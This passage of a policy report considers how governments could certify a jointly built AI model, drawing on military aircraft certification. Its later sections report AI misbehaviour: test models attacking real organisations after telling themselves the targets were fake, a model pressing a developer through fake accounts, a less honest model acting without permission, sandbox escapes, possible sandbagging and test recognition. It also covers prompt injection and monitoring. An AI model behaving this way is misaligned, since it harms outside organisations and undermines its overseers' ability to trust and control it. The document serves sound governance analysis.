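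Separate certification gives each government the most control over its own decision. It also creates the most work and the most opportunities for theft, because the authorities need either three copies of the weights or three sets of visitors to the site where the project keeps them. If Japan demanded more training to remove a dangerous ability, that would produce a new model, and Britain and Italy would have to repeat at least some of their tests. The partners could instead give each state its own version, but they would then have the same trouble with variants as the NH90 states.

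Joint assessment would follow the example of the A400M committee. Specialists from the three states would work at one site and share most of their findings. They could not easily share every test, because questions about nerve agents may reveal what the state that wrote them knows about the subject. Britain could run such a test alone and report only whether the model had stayed below an agreed danger level. Italy and Japan would then have to trust the British result, so they would have reason to examine the British authority first, as military authorities do under EMAD R. If each of the three states examined the other two authorities, this would take only six assessments, compared with 42 for seven states.

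A lead state would save more work, but the partners would have to choose it carefully. If Britain hosted the data centre and also certified the model, one government would both control the system and judge its safety. Japan could instead host the model while Britain certified it, which would make an improper approval harder to hide. A newly trained model would have no earlier approvals, unlike the tankers that the Dutch authority certifies.

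A supranational certifier would need a new treaty. Italy already answers to the European Commission for civilian models, but Britain and Japan do not. States have less reason to insist on deciding for themselves about a model than about a military aircraft, because a state that refuses the model still faces harm from its use elsewhere. A joint order to stop the model in all the partner states would protect that state better than its own ban. A state that gave up the right to decide might lose a model it considered safe and had come to depend on, but governments would probably still accept a shared power to stop a model more readily than a shared power to approve one.

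A state could stop a model on shared servers as quickly as Britain grounded its A400Ms only if the treaty let any one partner halt it for everyone. A partner could abuse this power to win a commercial argument, much as Germany may have refused two A400Ms in 2019 to put pressure on Airbus. A time limit would reduce the temptation. For example, one state could stop the model for up to two weeks, and a longer stop would need a second state's agreement. Halting the model on the shared servers would not affect a copy that had already left the project's computers.

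### Certifying states' regulatory systems

An early proposal applied the recognition of authorities to AI globally. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states' regulatory systems, not individual companies or models. Its assessors would check whether a state had adopted the international standards in law and could enforce them. The design follows the international bodies for civil aviation, shipping and anti-money laundering.

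Each state would continue to regulate its own industry. Under one version of the standards, it would have to license three things:

- the development and deployment of models whose training uses more than a set amount of computation, for example 10²⁴ arithmetic operations;
- companies that train models above a set amount of computation;
- data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 specialised chips.

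Developers would report their training plans, data and hardware before building a model, and they or outside assessors would evaluate its risks. The authors expected the threshold to change over time. Forethought's draft treaty of 2026 sets its limit at 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times higher.

States in the scheme would enforce certification through trade. They would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified states, and they could refuse to sell advanced chips to those states. They could also make these bans a condition of certification, so that a government would have to change its law to avoid enforcing the rules. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter account by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major states could begin before there is wide agreement.

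Civil aviation supplies the precedent. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether other countries meet international safety standards, and it can bar the airlines of a country that does not. States also act outside such assessments, as Britain did when it stopped flights to and from Sharm el Sheikh, Egypt, after a Russia-bound charter flight from there crashed in the Sinai desert in 2015. Trager and colleagues use the case to show how one state can decide for itself within an international framework, and how other states may then follow.

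For a joint model, this scheme would serve the same purpose as EMAD R. Italy could use it to check whether Britain had a competent regulator, but it would not establish that the model was safe or settle which of the three states should license it, so the partners would still need one of the four arrangements. The proposal also excludes AI that states build under their direct authority for military, intelligence or similarly sensitive purposes. It would therefore not cover a joint model for the three armies, though it might cover one for public services.

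The IAIO proposal assumed that leading states would soon introduce licensing, or something close to it, together with liability for harm. Three years later, the American order of June 2026 disclaims any power to license models, so the IAIO would have no federal licensing system to certify in the United States. The lack of such a system does not refute the design, but the design was meant to build on one.

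Later proposals differ. Trager and colleagues preferred domestic regulators to an IAEA for AI, because international inspectors inside the leading companies might carry secrets abroad, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* includes such an agency. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, which cites the 2023 proposal, recommends a conditional safety treaty. Forethought keeps trade as a reward for compliance but drops the independent certifier. Instead, the members of the leading AI project, who own it, would vote on whether an outside country was in good standing, and so would decide whether their potential rivals could trade in AI.

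### Owners as judges

Builders know best what they have made, which is why aircraft authorities rely heavily on the designer's declaration. But builders also have money and reputation at stake. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA whom Trager and colleagues quote, compared his inspectors to a lift-inspection company, saying that people would have less confidence in a lift if a sign said the owner of the house had checked it.

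Outside certification can also fail. In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021) describe two common ways this happens. A company may display a certificate without changing what it does, or it may faithfully follow a programme that doesn't achieve its purpose. They advise certifiers to put most weight on lasting governance practices, such as training developers, and to update technical criteria as AI changes. This would help an auditor, but a state deciding on a particular model would also need to know what that model can do.

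The American centre shows how easily a government tester can lose its distance from political leaders. In October 2026 CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* carried a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* adds that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Critics fear that officials could soften its findings to suit the industry. Others argue that closeness to the president could bring it more money and influence. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. More influence might help the centre as an adviser, but to certify models it would also have to be able to refuse one that the president wants released.

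One advantage of a joint project over a national one is that testers from one partner have less reason to defend another partner's work. This check is only partial, because all three governments would still have invested in the model. The governments could add testers who answer to none of the project's managers. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes one candidate, the AI Safety Project, a research body with its own computers and leading experts that would get access to models by agreement with developers. The treaty would have to guarantee that access, because companies can now easily withhold a model from Britain's institute.

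### Secrets and unequal partners

A certifier needs information that is worth stealing. Trager and colleagues warn that officials could learn a developer's algorithms and training methods, and that hackers could steal the officials' records. Even a technical standard may reveal something about how the best models work. But Trager and colleagues think regulators can write some useful tests without such knowledge. Tests for bias probably need little of it, and some tests for dangers to the public may not need much either.

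Forethought would include the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) partly because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. The choice of partners would affect how much evidence each could see. If Britain, Italy and Japan could not agree on access before they started, each might later have to rely on another state's summary when certifying a model. A partner should settle its access before it pays, while it can still make its contribution conditional on that access.

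The partners would also differ in skill. According to the Associated Press, the American centre receives $10 million a year, about one eighth of the British institute's budget. The country with the leading AI companies therefore has the smaller testing body. A state with few specialists would depend on its larger partners' analysis, as Belgium did on the A400M committee.

To help such states, Trager and colleagues propose that the IAIO inspect companies on a state's behalf, at its request, while the state keeps the power to punish violations. Similarly, in civil aviation, after an international audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there to correct the problems. Such help would let a weaker partner in a joint project form its own view, but it would take time, and the partner might have to start before the model existed.

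### States outside the project

A country that took no part in building the model could suffer a cyberattack or an epidemic that someone planned using the model. Aircraft pose a smaller problem of this kind. An accident usually harms people in or near the aircraft, and a state can refuse landing rights to a foreign military transport more easily than it can keep out a pathogen.

None of the four arrangements gives outsiders a say. Forethought would give countries in good standing limited access to the models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Half of the 10% of shares reserved for such countries would be divided equally. If 180 countries qualified, each would receive:

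5% ÷ 180 = about 0.03%.

The other half is allocated by population, so larger countries would get more of it. A seat on the board of governors requires more than 1% of the investment in the project, so most outsiders would have to invest that much to influence a decision on safety. Forethought admits that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to give any states besides the United States some control.

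Trager and colleagues would reserve seats on the IAIO's board for states without leading AI industries, alongside states with such industries and experts from outside government. This would give outside states influence over the standards but no power to delay a particular model. The three partners could go further by letting an outside state submit evidence that a model is dangerous and requiring the certifier to answer it before release. The outside state would not need to see the weights or have a veto.

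## What a safety certificate for an AI model could attest

An authority could issue something like an aircraft's type certificate for an AI model, stating that a particular version, with particular tools and safeguards, passed agreed tests for a specified use. The authority could not yet credibly estimate how often the model would cause serious harm.

### Failure rates, capability thresholds and safety cases

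Aircraft authorities set numerical failure targets for parts and require developers to trace software code to its requirements, but neither method transfers easily to an AI model. Training sets the model's weights automatically, so an auditor has no hand-written code to trace. Testers can measure how often a model fails on a set of tasks, but that failure rate may not hold for the different tasks users give it.

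Developers have instead adopted capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm and needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two thresholds, High for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical for models that could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI tracks these levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Under the framework, a High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

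A failure target limits how often harm may occur, whereas a capability threshold describes what a model can do. After a model crosses the threshold, someone still has to judge whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff makes a recommendation, the company's leadership can reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision. An outside authority would need to agree with the developer in advance on how much risk reduction is enough.

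A draft US bill promoted by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets a severity threshold. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that the government could block a release only if the model risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. This resembles aviation's category of catastrophic failures, but the article mentions no limit on probability. Without one, two evaluators could agree that a model might help someone kill 50 people but disagree over whether a one-in-a-million chance per year was acceptable.

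A safety case can combine these different kinds of evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Suppose a developer claims that its model will not help criminals break into hospital networks. The developer could argue that the model lacks the skill, that it refuses such requests, and that monitors would detect an attempt in time. If a test then shows that the model has the skill, the safety case depends entirely on the refusals and the monitors, so reviewers know to examine those next.

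OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledges that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

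The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes proposed measures that include tamper-proof records of what AI agents do and live monitoring that can pause a run. The measures cover only reinforcement learning, not the model's later use by staff or the public, so the closest aviation document is a permit to fly a prototype. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. OpenAI still conducts these reviews itself.

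Some specialists doubt that safety cases will work for advanced AI. Engineers normally begin a safety case by drawing a boundary around the system, specifying its operating conditions, and assuming that people will use it as intended. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, argues that doing this for a highly capable AI system immediately raises unsolved scientific problems. The boundary is hard to draw because an AI agent, unlike an aircraft in flight, can add parts to itself. It can write a program and run it on another computer, and it is unclear whether that program belongs to the system under review.

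On 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would concern whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text.

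Perplexity would be a poor basis for certification at present. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories cannot easily compare their perplexity values and that the measure does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. An aircraft authority, by contrast, can witness or repeat a manufacturer's tests.

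### What defines a model

A model's behavior in use depends on its weights, its standing instructions, the tools it can use, and the safeguards around it, so a certificate would have to specify all four. The table extrapolates from aircraft practice by applying EMAR 21's distinction between major and minor changes to each part.

| Part of the configuration | Change that would need new approval | Change that could be minor |
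|---|---|---|
| Weights | Any further training | Moving an identical copy to an equivalent server |
| Standing instructions | Removing a limit on what the model may do | Correcting a spelling mistake |
| Tools | Adding internet access or the ability to run programs | Replacing a calculator with an equivalent one |
| Safeguards, such as filters and monitors | Switching one off or making it less strict | Keeping the same records for longer |
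| Permitted use and users | Opening a staff tool to the public | Adding staff with the same training |

Further training belongs in the first column because a newer version can be less safe than the one it replaces. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after it did worse than its predecessor in tests of alignment, meaning how well a model acts as people intend. Astra was less honest about what it had done and went ahead without permission more often. The blogger thezvi quotes The Wall Street Journal's account of these results in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI hopes to train future models from the same base model, so an authority would have to judge each finished version separately.

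OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already sets some rules for reassessing models it has released and, in some cases, models it uses only internally. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company considers at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It must revise a report if later training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. These triggers resemble EMAR 21's test for a major change, but OpenAI only has to update its report, while an aircraft manufacturer has to obtain approval.

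### Adding internet access to an approved model

Suppose Britain, Italy and Japan have approved their joint model to summarise patient records on a closed hospital network. A hospital now wants it to search the internet for medical research. This change would leave the weights the same but greatly affect safety. Strangers could put text in front of the model, including web pages with hidden instructions to send them patient records. The model could also send those records out or attack other computers.

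The change is therefore major. It also removes the original approval's assumption that no data could leave the network, so under EMAR 21's approach the authority would normally apply its current requirements. Earlier tests of how accurately the model summarises a record should still apply if nothing in that task has changed, but earlier tests for data leaks do not, because the closed network would have blocked any attempt by the model to send records out.

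To gather new evidence, testers could build a copy of part of the web, plant hostile instructions in it, and count how often the model obeyed them. They would have to test the network barrier separately. OpenAI does this by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet from inside its training systems. In September 2026, one of its agents still found a gap in the restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

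The authority might then approve a narrower change. The hospital could download medical journals every night and let the model search the saved copies, which would provide most of the benefit without a live connection. If doctors needed current web pages, the certificate could limit the model to listed sites and forbid it from submitting anything to them. OpenAI has similarly chosen to train its frontier models without live internet access.

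### What tests can show

Developers typically evaluate models during training, before deployment and after it, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the independent evaluation organisation METR. In a capability test, the model attempts a task such as finding a security flaw. Success shows that the model has the ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it lacks it, because better instructions or tools might have led to success, or the model might have underperformed on purpose. In red-teaming, people or other models attack the safeguards. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but if every attack fails, there may still be weaknesses that these attackers did not find in the time they had.

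Even a good test result is less reassuring when a model has many users. If testers ran a model 3,000 times without a dangerous action, the statistical bound used earlier for the A400M's engines would still allow a rate of up to 0.1% per run. At that upper limit, a model that performs 10,000 tasks a day would take about ten dangerous actions daily. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which may not be true if the model can distinguish between the two.

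Suppose that a model acts dangerously in 1% of real tasks, always acts safely when it recognises a test, and recognises 90% of tests. Testers would see dangerous behaviour in only:

10% × 1% = 0.1% of tests.

They would underestimate the danger tenfold, and running more tests of the same kind would not correct the error. If a model recognizes a test, there is one less reason to believe that it behaves equally well elsewhere, though this does not prove that it behaves worse.

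This uncertainty has already led a government tester and an AI developer to disagree. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve harmful code. The institute and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested and that newer models behaved better. They disagree over whether the newer models did so because they were better trained or because they recognised the test. Better training should also improve behaviour in real use, but recognising a test might not. Testers could look for the cause by giving a model the same task in settings that resemble a test to different degrees and comparing the results.

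In a September 2026 proposal, OpenAI recommended tracking whether models recognise when they are being tested and setting limits beyond which work must stop. Tests can also miss problems for simpler reasons. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that a model for long-running tasks had misbehaved in internal use in ways earlier tests had not revealed. The company paused access, added monitoring, and replayed a small set of the cases. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the missed cases to be of low severity. Because the replay used known failures, it is weak evidence that the safeguards would catch new ones.

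### The evaluation incidents of 2026

A sound model can also cause harm if people set it up badly. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models' task was to break into fictional computers and retrieve hidden information. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

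Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found unauthorised access in six. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The models had their normal safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds for public release. The company claims these safeguards would have blocked the attacks. The first two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the unauthorised access.

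The failure resembles the A400M crash near Seville in 2015, after which Airbus reported no structural fault in the aircraft but a serious quality problem in its final assembly. A certificate for the model's design would not have covered the network connection or the missing safeguards. Somebody would also have had to approve the test site and its operators, much as aviation authorities approve factories and maintenance organisations. Anthropic's own list of missing precautions includes checking every route to the internet before the tests began and monitoring the records live.

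But the models were also partly at fault. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two alignment problems: reasoning towards a convenient conclusion, and willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task. The records support the later account. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet but convinced itself that it was not. A newer research model stopped when it found that its target was real. Anthropic warns that these isolated incidents, which occurred in different tests, do not prove that newer models are safer.

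### How Anthropic searched for more incidents

Certifiers would depend on developers to find and report such incidents, and Anthropic's first search missed one. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the AI agents that chose which records to examine overlooked some tests with internet access. Staff discovered these tests in August while preparing records for an outside review by METR. The tests contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

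Anthropic then searched about 481 million records from many kinds of testing and training. The first stage flagged 9.2 million records, or about 1.9%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then read the flagged records. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

The size of the search makes it unlikely that such incidents were common. It is less convincing evidence that there were only four. If a search detects each incident with a probability of only one half, its chance of finding all four known ones is still:

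(1/2)⁴ = 1/16, or about 6%.

The known incidents may also have been the easiest to detect. Anthropic used its own model to review the behaviour of related models, which might share its blind spots. A certifier could test the search by adding invented incidents to the records, without telling Anthropic where they were, and counting how many the search found.

### Where the comparison with aircraft fails

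Every copy of a model has the same weights and therefore the same faults. In the July disclosure, four separate runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same real organisation after making the same mistake about the target. This weakens the common safeguard of using one model to check another. As with the two locks on the cargo ramp, the second check adds much only if it fails independently of the first. If a model overlooks a danger in one case out of 1,000, an independent checker with the same error rate would cut this to one in a million, but a copy of the model may miss exactly the same cases. The A400M's four engines also share their software, but a popular model may have many thousands of copies running at once. One advantage of shared weights is that a developer that keeps the model on its own servers can correct every copy together, while an air force has to inspect each aircraft.

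Aircraft certification mainly covers accidents and errors. Unlike pilots, some users of AI models deliberately look for ways to make the system fail. If a safeguard fails for one request in a million, the risk is small for an ordinary user, but an attacker who finds the right request can repeat it and share it. The average failure rate is therefore a poor measure of the danger. A certifier would need to estimate how much skill and time an attack requires, and repeat the estimate as attackers improve.

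Testing is dangerous in both fields, but authorities can limit the danger a test flight poses to people on the ground by choosing where the aircraft flies. Anthropic's tests affected organisations that did not know they were involved. In July 2026, models under test at OpenAI escaped from an isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI accepts in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capabilities. Making a test more realistic, for example by allowing real internet access, can also make it more dangerous.

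The record of AI models in service is also short and incomplete. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database lists 30 incidents involving autonomous AI agents since 2022, according to ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*. The article also reports that OpenAI alone disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms, so the database either groups cases together or misses many. Calculating an accident rate would also require the total hours that agents worked, which ITWeb does not give.

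If a million people each used a model for an hour a day, it would accumulate far more hours in one day than the A400M flew in all its tests before OCCAR accepted it. But developers replace models quickly, and it is uncertain how much of one version's record applies to the next. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. An air force also knows when it has lost an aircraft, whereas harm from a model can go unnoticed, as the January incident did for about seven months.

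### Whether early aviation is a fair precedent

Supporters of AI certification can reply that the first aircraft authorities had no long service record either. If they had required one before allowing any flights, no aircraft could have built one up. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, which recommends aviation as a model for governing AI, credits aviation's rules with adapting from propeller aircraft to jets that can land themselves, and airlines now carry five billion passengers a year.

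Certification does not have to wait for decades of data. Even now, a new aircraft type enters service with no operating record of its own, though its certifiers can use codes and failure limits based on experience with earlier aircraft. Without that experience, the first certifiers could not have justified a limit of one failure in a billion hours. An AI certificate issued today would have to be similarly modest, stating which tests a model had passed without promising an accident rate.

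Conditions in early aviation also made it easier to learn from accidents. Aircraft were few and carried few people, crashes were hard to miss, and a fault in one design did not immediately affect the whole world. A developer can release an AI model to millions of people in a day and may never learn of some of the harm it causes. The precedent therefore supports starting with few users and a narrow purpose, under a certificate that expires and requires the developer to report incidents. The authority could widen the approval as evidence accumulated. This approach would not be safe for a model whose weights were public, because nobody could recall the copies if a serious fault emerged in the first months.
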